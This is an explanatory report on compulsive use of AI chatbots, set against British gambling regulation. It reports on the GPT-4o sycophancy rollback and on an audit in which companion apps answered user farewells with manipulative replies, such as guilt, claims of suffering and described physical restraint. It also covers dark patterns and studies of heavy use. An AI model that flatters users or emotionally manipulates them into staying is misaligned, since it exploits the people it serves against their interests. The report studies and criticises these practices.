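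Many users immediately complained about the GPT‑4o update. The model told one person who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and called the launch "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

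The withdrawal did not end the problem. OpenAI went back to its March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But the March version seems to have been one of the last couple of updates that chief executive Sam Altman called "too sycophant-y and annoying". GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5.

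OpenAI's explanation fits earlier research. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 study in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, found that models trained to predict human preferences often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people who discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They nevertheless rated its replies higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again for similar problems.

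Whether flattery increases actual use is less certain. Cheng measured intentions, and HH differed from the previous model in many ways besides its manner. Platformer reported that engagement fell when OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but other features were changing too. All three findings suggest that flattery increases use, but none isolates its effect on how often people come back.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI also began estimating how many users show signs of trouble. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users,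 the second figure would mean about 1.2 million people, though neither figure counts people who have tried and failed to cut down.

### When the user says goodbye

Some users of companion chatbots say goodbye before they close the app, which signals that the session is about to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found an explicit farewell in 11.5% of conversations on the app Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. People were more likely to say goodbye in longer conversations.

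The researchers then tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then sent a standard farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
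| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. With Flourish included, the average is 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Chatbots also claimed that they would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

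The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a possessive goodbye may have suited some of the roles. Still, the large differences between apps, including Flourish, whose companion let people leave, suggest that companies have some influence over how often these replies occur.

In the first of three experiments, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then had to send a farewell. The chatbot answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column gives those ratings.

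| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
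| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer. De Freitas and colleagues say engagement rose by up to 14 times, but only the number of messages rose by nearly that much, and it started from almost nothing. Time spent rose about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half.

Curiosity explained much of the extra engagement after the "one more thing" message. Anger explained some of the extra messages after other replies, as people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain the extra engagement. Many people were polite, including one who offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST" when the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm. The researchers read some of the continued conversations, and about three quarters of the people in them repeated that they wanted to leave.

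In another experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so prior attachment wasn't necessary either.

A company that A/B tested these six replies and kept the winner would choose "one more thing", which held people longest and did not make readers significantly more likely to quit the app. The clingy and coercive replies would probably lose in the long run because people recognise and dislike them. Market pressure may therefore remove the crudest tactics but leave the most effective one.

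The behavior in these experiments is closer to compulsive use than the behavior in the picture experiment, because people stayed after saying they would leave. But they did so once, in a paid study with an unfamiliar chatbot, after researchers had told them to say goodbye. Nobody has shown that such replies make people lose control of their use over weeks or months.

### A list of 37 dark patterns

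Designers call an interface feature that tricks or pressures people into acting against their own interests a dark pattern. In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, published a list of 37 that could apply to chatbots. For *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) collected patterns that researchers had described in games, websites and social media, kept those relevant to chatbots, and looked for examples. They sorted the patterns into five groups:

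- Collecting and keeping more data than users expect.
- Misleading users about facts or about what the chatbot is.
- Prolonging use at the expense of users' autonomy.
- Creating a false social or emotional connection.
- Pressing users to spend money.

The third group is the most relevant to compulsive use. It includes variable rewards, rewards for logging in on consecutive days, and replies that end with a follow-up question or a teaser. One ChatGPT reply ended by offering to reveal something "if you want". As with the "one more thing" goodbye and the hidden picture, the user has to keep using the product to get the withheld content.

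The list doesn't show how common or harmful the patterns are. Some examples are hypothetical, and Joshi and colleagues say they found no evidence that companies target users at vulnerable moments. Their case for variable rewards relies on Shen and Yoon's untested argument about dopamine. Other examples look like ordinary good service. The report treats ChatGPT and Claude asking about the size of a room before recommending furniture as a way of extracting personal information, although a human decorator would ask the same question.

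Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot can display a dark pattern that nobody designed, because its replies come from a statistical model. They judge patterns by their effect on the user, whatever the developer intended. Their recommendations include natural stopping points, easy ways to leave, usage summaries, and simulated emotion that stays off unless users turn it on.

### Useful engagement and its substitutes

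Companies reply that people come back to a good product because it helps them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," it adds. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

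This is a reasonable defence when it comes to time, since heavy use costs a company money under a flat subscription and many services cap it. But companies can also use caps to sell upgrades. Joshi and colleagues note that ChatGPT counts down the messages a user has left with a better model and then suggests a more expensive plan.

Return visits are a less convincing measure of usefulness, because HH did well on them. OpenAI has continued to pursue them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. But OpenAI had released that version despite the risk that people would find it colder, as some did. It was evidently willing to give up some engagement, though perhaps only briefly.

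Visits and time spent cannot distinguish a more useful chatbot from one that merely takes longer to use. For example, one user might ask a chatbot ten questions a day, at three minutes each. After an update, she still asks ten questions a day, but teasers and follow-ups stretch each one to six minutes. A second user starts with the same habit, but his chatbot improves so much that he begins asking 20 questions a day, still at three minutes each. Both return daily and now spend an hour a day instead of half an hour, but only the second user gets more done. Measuring minutes per finished task would show the difference, but this measure is of little use for companion chatbots, whose users often have no task to finish.

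Outsiders could judge a company's claims much better if they could see:

- The results of launch tests, including the versions the company rejected and any objections from staff. The favourable numbers for HH would have been misleading without the warnings from the team that tried it.
- The reward signals used in training, and how their weights changed between versions.
- Results for the heaviest users separately, since an average can hide serious trouble among a few.
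- How often people continue after saying goodbye, and whether they are later glad they did.
- Answers from users of each version, some weeks later, to questions such as whether they had spent more time than they wanted.

Outsiders can run some checks without the company's help. De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps this way, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the researchers who ran the sycophancy experiments want models' behaviour audited before release. Such audits can show how a product treats its users, but finding out how those users fare requires data that usually only the company has.

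A company could produce the most direct evidence by removing a feature, such as teasers, for a random half of its users for a month, then comparing what the two groups got done and asking how satisfied they were. If the group without teasers spent less time on the product but accomplished as much and was just as satisfied, the other group's extra time had not benefited them.

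## Evidence of compulsive use among AI users

Some people say they can't stop using AI chatbots, even after deleting the app several times. Most of these reports appear on online forums. Researchers have also surveyed users, run a four-week trial and searched ChatGPT's records for signs of trouble. Much of this work measures heavy or emotional use, which is not necessarily compulsive.

### What users describe on Reddit

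Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for people who described themselves as addicted to, dependent on or hooked on AI chatbots. The posts dated from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to April 2025. Software ranked the posts by relevance, the lead researcher screened the top ones, and the team included up to three comments for each. This produced 794 entries, and 334 of them, from 14 forums, described the writer's own addictive use. Three coders classified the entries and agreed fairly well (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

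Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The most common were:

| Symptom | What it means here | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The chatbot dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | 109 | 55% |
| Conflict | Use interferes with other tasks and normal functioning | 63 | 32% |
| Emotional dysregulation | The person struggles to manage their feelings | 47 | 24% |
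| Relapse | The person can't cut down | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | The person feels bad when they can't use it | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | Use gives a thrill or changes the person's mood | 28 | 14% |
| Cognitive change | Mental abilities, such as writing, seem to decline | 24 | 12% |

The percentages leave out the 137 entries that mentioned no symptom. Among all 334 entries, conflict falls to 19% and relapse to 13%. These people weren't asked a set list of questions, so someone who didn't mention relapsing may still have relapsed. The table is therefore a better guide to what people complain about than to how common each symptom is.

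Several of the symptoms come from Griffiths's components of addiction. Salience is the most common but, as with video games, a poor guide to who has a problem. Conflict and relapse are closest to the definition of compulsive use. One user described repeatedly deleting and reinstalling the app Character.AI, losing any regular sleep schedule, and promising to stop for the night only to find that hours had passed. If the account is accurate, this is compulsive use. (Shen and colleagues paraphrased the posts to protect the writers' privacy.)

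Users did not show tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time for the same effect. Some did spend more time with chatbots, but more often users opened additional conversations or began using chatbots for new purposes. Shen and colleagues suggest that this broadening may be a form of tolerance. However, people also broaden their use of any tool they find useful, so this is weak evidence of addiction.

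The coders could assign 224 entries to one of three types:

- Escapist Roleplay (125 entries): users became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters, often preferring them to their own lives. Many said they already had a problem with maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life.
- Pseudosocial Companion (86): users became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was the background they mentioned most often.
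- Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13): users kept asking questions long after it had stopped doing them any good, sometimes telling themselves that they were being productive.

Role-play and companionship overlap, so the coders had to choose a main type when an entry fitted both. Sexual content appeared in 23 entries and did not clearly belong to any one type. The third group, endless questioning, may be small because people who do it are less likely to see it as an addiction or to join a forum about it, so its size doesn't establish that endless questioning is rarely a problem.

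In 79 entries, users reported whether an attempt to recover had worked. Simply breaking the habit, for instance by deleting the app, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. Among role-players, substitutes such as writing stories, drawing or a new hobby helped in 18 of 19 cases. Spending more time with real people helped all four companion users who reported trying it and none of the three role-players. These numbers are very small, and people may be more likely to post about successes than failures, but the results fit the idea that the types meet different needs.

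Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative and thought the company knew its app was addictive.

### The AI Genie and unpredictable rewards

Shen and colleagues use the term "AI Genie" for the main attraction of chatbots, which is that users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. With a prompt, they can explore almost any topic or character and adjust the story and tone to their taste. One user couldn't stop thinking about how to continue the many stories they had started. Another had built a perfect fantasy world in which they controlled everything.

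The coders recorded nine design features that users blamed for their problem, and 93 entries across the three types named at least one. Customisation came up in 32 of these entries, the limitless nature of chatbots in 27, agreeableness in 18 and instant feedback in only four. None of the nine features was randomness or variation in the replies, which is some evidence against the idea that unpredictable rewards explain compulsive chatbot use.

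No user described being drawn in by not knowing whether the next answer would be any good. The closest was one who found AI search engines more addictive than ordinary browsing because of "the variety of new responses you can get", which is a comment about novelty.

The absence of complaints about randomness means more here than it would in most studies, because Shen and Yoon had good reason to notice such complaints. They had proposed non-deterministic replies as an addictive feature a year earlier, and that paper informed the coding.

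Still, people may not know why they keep doing something. A user who regenerates a love scene six times may remember only that she got the scene she wanted. The posts don't record how often people regenerated replies, so finding out would require chat logs. A user may also know roughly what she will get but not how good it will be. One person in the study found a very specific sexual scenario that wasn't available elsewhere, but conceded it might not have been well written.

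Relief may explain compulsive use better than unpredictable rewards do. Many users turned to a chatbot because they were lonely or stressed, and it made them feel better for a while. This is negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant, even when the relief is predictable. One user wrote that chatting with AI was the only thing that relieved their stress, and that doing anything else made their chest hurt.

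The AI Genie is evidence against unpredictable reward as the main explanation for role-play and companion use. It is still consistent with some comparisons to gambling, because Schüll's machine gamblers also wanted a reliable escape more than they wanted to win. It provides little evidence about image generators, because the researchers searched for people with chatbot problems.

### OpenAI's records and the four-week trial

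People who post about addiction have already decided that they have a problem. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out to look at a wider range of users.

One study analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model, rather than a person, read each conversation and answer set questions about it, such as whether the user seemed lonely or emotionally dependent, or whether the chatbot used a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

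Power users showed every emotional sign more often than other users did, and some signs more than twice as often. Most power users still rarely showed any particular sign. Among about 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not.

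The researchers also followed power users for up to three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, the share of conversations with emotional signs mostly stayed level or fell, though it rose for a minority. This is some evidence that heavy use does not normally escalate. However, a person whose conversations become less emotional may still spend more hours on them, and a bereavement or a new job could explain a change in either direction.

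The other study, the trial by Fang and colleagues, randomly assigned people to one of nine groups. Each group combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, practical topics or a free choice). Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and received $100 for finishing. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

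A revised summary by Fang and colleagues reports no significant effects of the randomly assigned conditions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries also write that voice mode "didn't make a difference." The people who chose to use the chatbot most fared worst. In the heaviest-using tenth, emotional dependence and problematic use increased over the study, and people socialised less.

The trial didn't assign people to use ChatGPT for longer, so people may have used it more because they were lonely, or become lonelier because they talked to it instead of their friends. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial also can't separate its overall effect from other changes in people's lives that month.

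Phang and colleagues reported that voice users felt less lonely and less dependent than text users once the analysis adjusted for time spent. This adjustment could hide a harm, because if an engaging voice leads people to talk for longer, comparing only people who talked for equally long removes part of its effect. The engaging voice with free choice of topic was the most common condition in the heaviest-using tenth of participants, but that tenth contained about 98 people, or 11 per condition on average, so this condition could easily have come first by chance.

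The trial is also a weak test of severe problems. Most participants aimed for about the required 140 minutes over four weeks, which some of the Reddit users would have spent in one evening. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they could not measure any change in the first few days.

### How many people are affected

OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment is still the most widely quoted figure. OpenAI published its analysis in October 2025, alongside *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) gives the same percentage for users whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The two figures describe different signs, though some people may show both.

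A small percentage is hard to measure accurately because even a very low error rate matters when almost everyone is unaffected. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI cautioned that the conversations it was looking for are rare and difficult to detect. Suppose that only 0.05% of users are really attached in this way. A test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users would flag 0.145% of all users, close to the published figure, but about two thirds of those flagged would be false alarms. OpenAI's test may be much better than this.

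The estimate could also understate compulsive use. It counts attachment within a single week, so the share affected at some point in a year would be higher. It leaves out people who can't stop asking ChatGPT questions but feel no affection for it, and everyone who uses a different product. On the other hand, it may include people who are very attached to the chatbot but talk to it for ten minutes a day without any trouble.

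Surveys show that emotional use is far more common than 0.15%. In May 2026, the polling company YouGov, working with The Washington Post and Elon University, interviewed 4,000 American adults and selected a representative sample of 1,000 regular AI users. According to a Korean news report by 김 (2026), *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, 27% of respondents went to chatbots with personal, emotional or social questions. Half of those said the conversations made them feel better when stressed or upset.

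The same news report describes a survey of 1,110 young Korean job seekers, 70% of whom had confided in generative AI. When they had a worry, 26% turned first to AI, 31% to a friend and 18% to family.

None of this measures how common compulsive use is. The 27% would include a person who asks a chatbot how to apologise to her sister and never thinks about the chatbot again. To estimate prevalence, a survey would have to ask a representative sample whether they had repeatedly tried and failed to cut down, and whether their use had damaged their work, sleep or relationships.

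### What the questionnaires measure

Many researchers have tried to measure AI addiction with questionnaires. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use, most of them surveys. Three appeared in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 21 in 2025, although the search ended in July 2025. Seventeen of the 37 came from China, and 20 used college or university students. The results may therefore describe students under academic pressure as much as AI users in general.

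Dagnino and colleagues found that the studies often claimed to measure one thing and asked about another. They regrouped the results according to what the questions actually covered:

| What the questions covered | What went with higher scores |
|---|---|
| Addiction-like or compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, escapism, low self-esteem, being younger, being male |
| Over-reliance on AI for thinking | Negative feelings about studying, unmet psychological needs, trust in AI, knowledge of AI |
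| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the chatbot as warm, sentient or emotionally intelligent |

Researchers studying addiction-like use examined depression more consistently than any other correlate. All four studies that looked at it found a positive relationship, though its strength varied widely. Compulsive ChatGPT use was also associated with burnout, anxiety and poor sleep.

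Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show whether depressed people turn to AI or heavy AI use makes people depressed. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed adolescents more than once and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. This supports the view that people often turn to AI because they are already unhappy. However, it is only one study, and Dagnino and colleagues still consider the direction of cause and effect unsettled.

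The questionnaires are a bigger problem. Researchers adapted some from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or computers, and one study borrowed items from a scale for fast food. One set of questions mixed "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first is a sign of impaired control, but the second might describe anyone who finds ChatGPT better than a search engine.

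Adding answers about frequent use to answers about loss of control can give two very different people the same score. For example, a scale might have six questions about frequent use and four about loss of control, each scored from 1 to 5. A contented programmer who uses AI all day could score 5 on the first six and 1 on the other four, for a total of 34. A student who uses it less but can't stop when he needs to sleep could score 3 on the first six and 4 on the rest, which also makes 34, even though only the student has a problem.

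Two measures can also correlate because their questions overlap. One study in the review compared AI dependence with anxiety about AI, but its dependence scale already contained questions about anxiety, so some correlation was almost guaranteed.

A few studies measured people's performance rather than how they said they felt. In one experiment, students who had been working with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding tasks once it was unavailable. This is a real harm of relying on AI, but it involves losing skill or practice rather than control over using it.

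### Whether to call it an addiction

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". They argue that new technologies often cause moral panics and that researchers have a history of treating ordinary enthusiasm as illness. When they wrote, there were at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, a behaviour should count as an addiction only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment (no longer being able to manage ordinary parts of life). They found no robust evidence of this for chatbots.

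The argument is partly circular because its criteria are borrowed from other disorders. If a questionnaire takes the symptoms of drug addiction and replaces "the drug" with "ChatGPT", some people will always score highly, but the score doesn't establish that they have anything like a drug addiction. The trial had this weakness too, because it measured problematic use with a scale that Yu and colleagues had built from the proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder.

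Shen and colleagues present their Reddit study as a reply to the critics. The users they studied described lost sleep, neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit, the kinds of consequence the critics had asked for. The study is good evidence that such cases exist, but it doesn't fully meet the demand for robust evidence, since no clinician examined these people and nobody verified what they said.

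Even if every account is true, AI may not be the underlying problem. One user wrote that they had long struggled with maladaptive daydreaming and that Character.AI had made it far more intense. A therapist might reasonably treat the daydreaming, or another user's loneliness, and regard the chatbot as its latest outlet. But making an existing problem far more intense is still a harm. It is similarly hard to identify the underlying problem in gambling, since some people gamble to escape depression.

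Frenkenberg and Hochman (2025), whom Dagnino and colleagues quote, write that AI dependency is "now being recognized as a specific form of behavioral addiction", but neither the DSM-5 nor the ICD-11 recognises it as one. Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish dependence from addiction and consider dependence generally less severe.

Dagnino and colleagues agree with much of the objection. They warn against treating all reliance on AI as a disorder, and compare much of it to using a calculator. But they think criteria borrowed from other addictions miss what is distinctive about chatbots, which, unlike gambling machines, adapt to a user's feelings and simulate empathy. Questions about tolerance and withdrawal may therefore fail to identify someone who increasingly prefers a chatbot to other people. If so, the existing scales overestimate compulsive use among contented users of AI as a practical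 tool and underestimate it among unhappy users of AI companions.

The two sides disagree less about individual cases than their papers' titles suggest. Shen and colleagues also warn against treating everyday behaviour as illness, and Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues set out what evidence would change their minds. They mainly disagree about which mistake to risk while the evidence is thin. Calling heavy use an addiction too early could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation, while waiting too long could leave people without help. This choice matters more to doctors and insurers than to designers, because a company can make an app easier to close without waiting for a diagnosis.

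### The evidence for each product

The strength of the evidence differs a great deal between products, partly because researchers have paid much more attention to chatbots.

| Product | Main evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Companion and role-play chatbots | Detailed accounts of failed attempts to stop, and surveys linking attachment to loneliness | Good evidence that some people use them compulsively, but no reliable estimate of how many |
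| General-purpose chatbots | Platform records, a four-week trial, many student surveys and some forum accounts | Good evidence that the heaviest users fare worse on average, but weak evidence that the chatbot is the cause |
| Coding agents | Individual programmers' accounts of sleepless weeks and excessive prompting | Mostly anecdotal |
| Image and video generators | Personal essays, comparisons with gacha and complaints about wasted credits | Mostly anecdotal, and few of the accounts describe trying and failing to stop |

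Evidence on image generators and coding agents is thin, but this does not mean that they are safer. They resemble slot machines more than companion chatbots do, because their results vary more in usefulness and another try often costs money. Yet the most convincing accounts of lost control come from role-play and companionship, where users praise the chatbot for giving them what they want. A product's resemblance to a slot machine has therefore been a poor guide to where these accounts appear.

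Compulsive use of coding agents is particularly hard to measure with the existing questionnaires, because a programmer whose job depends on an agent could score highly for salience and withdrawal without using it compulsively. More revealing questions would be whether she keeps starting new tasks at midnight after deciding to go to bed, and whether she still does so on holiday.

The evidence of compulsive use is much stronger for gaming machines than for AI products. Both diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder, so researchers can recruit people with a diagnosis and compare them with other players. Experiments on individual machine features have often had mixed results, but there is little doubt that some machine gamblers lose control and suffer serious harm. Much of that harm is also easier to verify than lost time, because bank statements record financial losses.

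Compulsive AI use has no diagnosis, so a comparable study of AI users would have to recruit them another way. It could compare people who had deleted and reinstalled the same app at least three times in a year with people who used it for just as many hours but had never wanted to stop.

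## Gambling rules built into the product

Regulators acted before researchers had settled which features of a gambling machine cause harm. Since 2021 Britain has restricted how fast an online slot can run, when it can play winning music and, more recently, how much a player can stake on each spin. These rules apply to every player, including those who haven't recognised a problem or asked for help. AI companies could adopt a version of each rule, but some versions would hinder designers and programmers who use AI much more than the original rules hinder gamblers.

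### Expected loss per hour

One way to compare such rules is by their effect on the average amount a player loses in an hour:

expected hourly loss = stake × rounds per hour × (1 − return to player)

A slot that takes 2.5 seconds per spin can run 1,440 spins an hour. If it returns 95% of stakes, a £2 spin costs the player 10p on average, which adds up to £144 an hour.

| Stake | Seconds per spin | Spins per hour | Expected loss per hour |
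|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2.5 | 1,440 | £144 |
| £5 | 2.5 | 1,440 | £360 |
| £2 | 5 | 720 | £72 |

Doubling the time per spin has the same effect as halving the stake if the player changes nothing else. But a player who responds by playing for two hours instead of one still loses £144.

The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* describes one aim of a stake limit as a "theoretical cap on losses per given time period". This cap is calculated as an average loss, so an unlucky player can lose far more. At £2 a spin and 2.5 seconds per spin, a player could lose at most £2,880 in an hour, if every spin paid nothing.

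Few people play online slots at full speed for the maximum stake. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the average session in early 2026 lasted 15 minutes and contained 124 spins, or about one every seven seconds. The operator kept £3.82 per session, or roughly £15 an hour. Limits on speed and stakes therefore change most sessions little and mainly affect the fastest and most expensive ones.

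### The British rules

The Gambling Commission (2021) began with online slots because they had the highest average losses per player of any online gambling product. Players spent an average of £67 a month on slots, compared with £45 on real-event betting and £36 on casino products. The law firm Wiggin's *Gambling White Paper Timeline* lists the rules that followed in 2025.

| In force from | Applies to | Rule |
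|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Online slots | At least 2.5 seconds per spin |
| | | No autoplay, which starts new spins automatically |
| | | No features that speed up play or give an illusion of control |
| | | No celebration of payouts equal to or below the stake |
| | | Net winnings or losses and time played shown on screen |
| January 2025 | Other online casino games | At least 5 seconds per game |
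| | | No features for playing several games at once |
| | | No celebration of payouts equal to or below the stake |
| | | Net spend and time shown on screen |
| April 2025 | Online slots | Maximum stake of £5 per spin |
| May 2025 | Online slots, players aged 18 to 24 | Maximum stake of £2 per spin |

The 2021 package also banned "reverse withdrawals" across online gambling, which had let players cancel a request to withdraw money and gamble it instead. In January 2025 the bans on autoplay and on features that speed up results were extended to every online gambling product.

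The stake limits do not cover roulette or blackjack, according to Gambling Commission guidance. On a single-zero roulette wheel, the house keeps an average of one thirty-seventh of stakes, so someone who bets £100 every five seconds can expect to lose about £1,950 an hour, more than five times as much as a slots player betting the new maximum.

Similar rules are coming to physical machines. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new Category B machines, the higher-stakes type found in casinos and betting shops, will have to show the player's net position. They will not be allowed to have turbo modes or "slam stops", which let players end a spin early. Existing machines are exempt, so the old designs will stay in use until venues replace them.

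### What happened after 2021

The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compares data from a sample of gambling companies for the six months before and after the 2021 rules took effect.

| Online slots | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Total spins in six months | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
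| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing over £50 in a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Commission concluded that play had become less intense. If the figures for sessions and spins come from the same companies, the average session fell from about 182 spins to 155. Slower games could have caused this, but so could new casual players, or regular players who split the same amount of gambling into shorter sessions. Long sessions became a smaller share of the total, but their number rose by about 6%.

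Players do not seem to have made up for slower games by betting more per spin. The number of stakes above £100 fell by more than half, from 396,442 to 174,943. However, some companies had set their own maximum stakes, and the Gambling Commission thinks these probably had a greater effect on people who used to bet heavily than the design rules did.

Survey results were mixed. Fewer people reported playing several slots at once, and there was no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed the games less or that players had moved to illegal sites. But the Gambling Commission found that people were not significantly better at keeping to the time they had meant to play, which is the outcome closest to compulsive use. The Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had changed, because the national health survey had altered its method between 2018 and 2021.

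The comparison is weak evidence in either direction. It has no group of players who kept the old games, and the Covid-19 pandemic was disrupting gambling habits at the time. Many companies had already adopted some of the changes voluntarily, so people in the "before" group may have been playing games that already included them. The surveys asked about the previous 12 months, which could include time before and after the change, and they often had too few problem gamblers to analyse separately. Because all the rules took effect together, the comparison cannot separate the effect of each one.

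### What happened after the stake limits

Slots revenue continued to rise after the stake limits began. In the first three months of 2026, the largest operators kept £773 million of players' stakes, 12% more than a year earlier. Online casino revenue for the financial year rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion, as Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*.

Over the same year, the average number of spins per session fell from 136 to 124, and the average loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82. These figures imply that the average loss per spin rose from 2.95p to 3.08p, although a cap on large stakes should lower it if nothing else changes. Players may have staked more within the limit, or the games may have paid back less. The published totals do not distinguish between these explanations.

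The share of long sessions also fell, from 5.9% to 4.4% over the year to early 2026. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) shows a similar fall, from 6.2% to 4.4%, in the quarter before. Some operators had changed how they measured session length, which may explain part of the fall.

The limits could have worked even though revenue rose, because totals for millions of accounts may not show a fall in losses among people already suffering harm. The government wanted to prevent runaway losses in that group and named lower average session losses among them as a sign of success. The National Centre for Social Research is studying the stake limits with surveys, interviews, diaries and operators' data. Sutcliffe (2026) says in *Evaluation update* that the centre's report is planned for the end of 2026 and cautions that it will not be the final assessment of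 the wider reforms.

### Experiments on speed and stakes

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one feature at a time. *A speed-of-play limit reduces gambling expenditure in an online roulette game*, by Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,002 British adults who had played online roulette before. Each received £4 to bet on a commercial game with a maximum stake of £2. The slowed-down version allowed only one spin every 60 seconds. Spins came 89 seconds apart on average in that version and 21 seconds apart in the normal one, according to CQUniversity, where Newall worked.

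People with the slower game bet less money in total because they made fewer spins and did not raise their bets enough to make up the difference. However, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* notes that they spent more time gambling.

The trial supports a much stricter rule than the one Britain adopted. It tested a limit of one spin a minute, while Britain's minimum for roulette is five seconds per spin. The average player in the normal group already took 21 seconds between spins, so the British minimum would not have slowed that player down. Participants also bet small amounts of the researchers' money, so the trial can't show how someone chasing large losses would react.

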